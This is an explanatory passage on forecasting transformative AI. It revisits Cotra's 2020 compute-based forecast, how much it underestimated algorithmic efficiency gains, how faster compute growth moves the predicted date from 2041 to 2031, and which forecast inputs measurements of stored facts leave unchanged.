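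The 2020 forecast was also most wrong about algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and she assumed somewhat slower progress for transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, she assumed efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but it actually improved by about 200%. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, although he still called computing power perhaps the most important resource. His colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

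Going from GPT-3's roughly 10²³ operations to Cotra's medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10³⁴ takes 21 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and 11 years if it grows 10.7-fold. The faster rate moves the date from 2041 to 2031 without changing the model's size. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar result from a fuller calculation, in which a 2023 forecasting model descended from Cotra's gives 2030 with updated growth rates and the original anchors.

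Measurements of stored facts don't change the forecast's other inputs. The estimate of how many operations the brain performs each second stays the same, because a synapse passes on signals whether or not it helps to store a fact. The measurements also don't show how long a model must wait for feedback, which changes Cotra's answer by a factor of 10 million, or how many examples it needs to learn a skill. A more useful experiment would be to train models of several sizes with the same amount of reinforcement learning and test them on work that calls for judgment. If the small models did nearly as well as the large ones, a forecaster could lower the parameter count with much more confidence.
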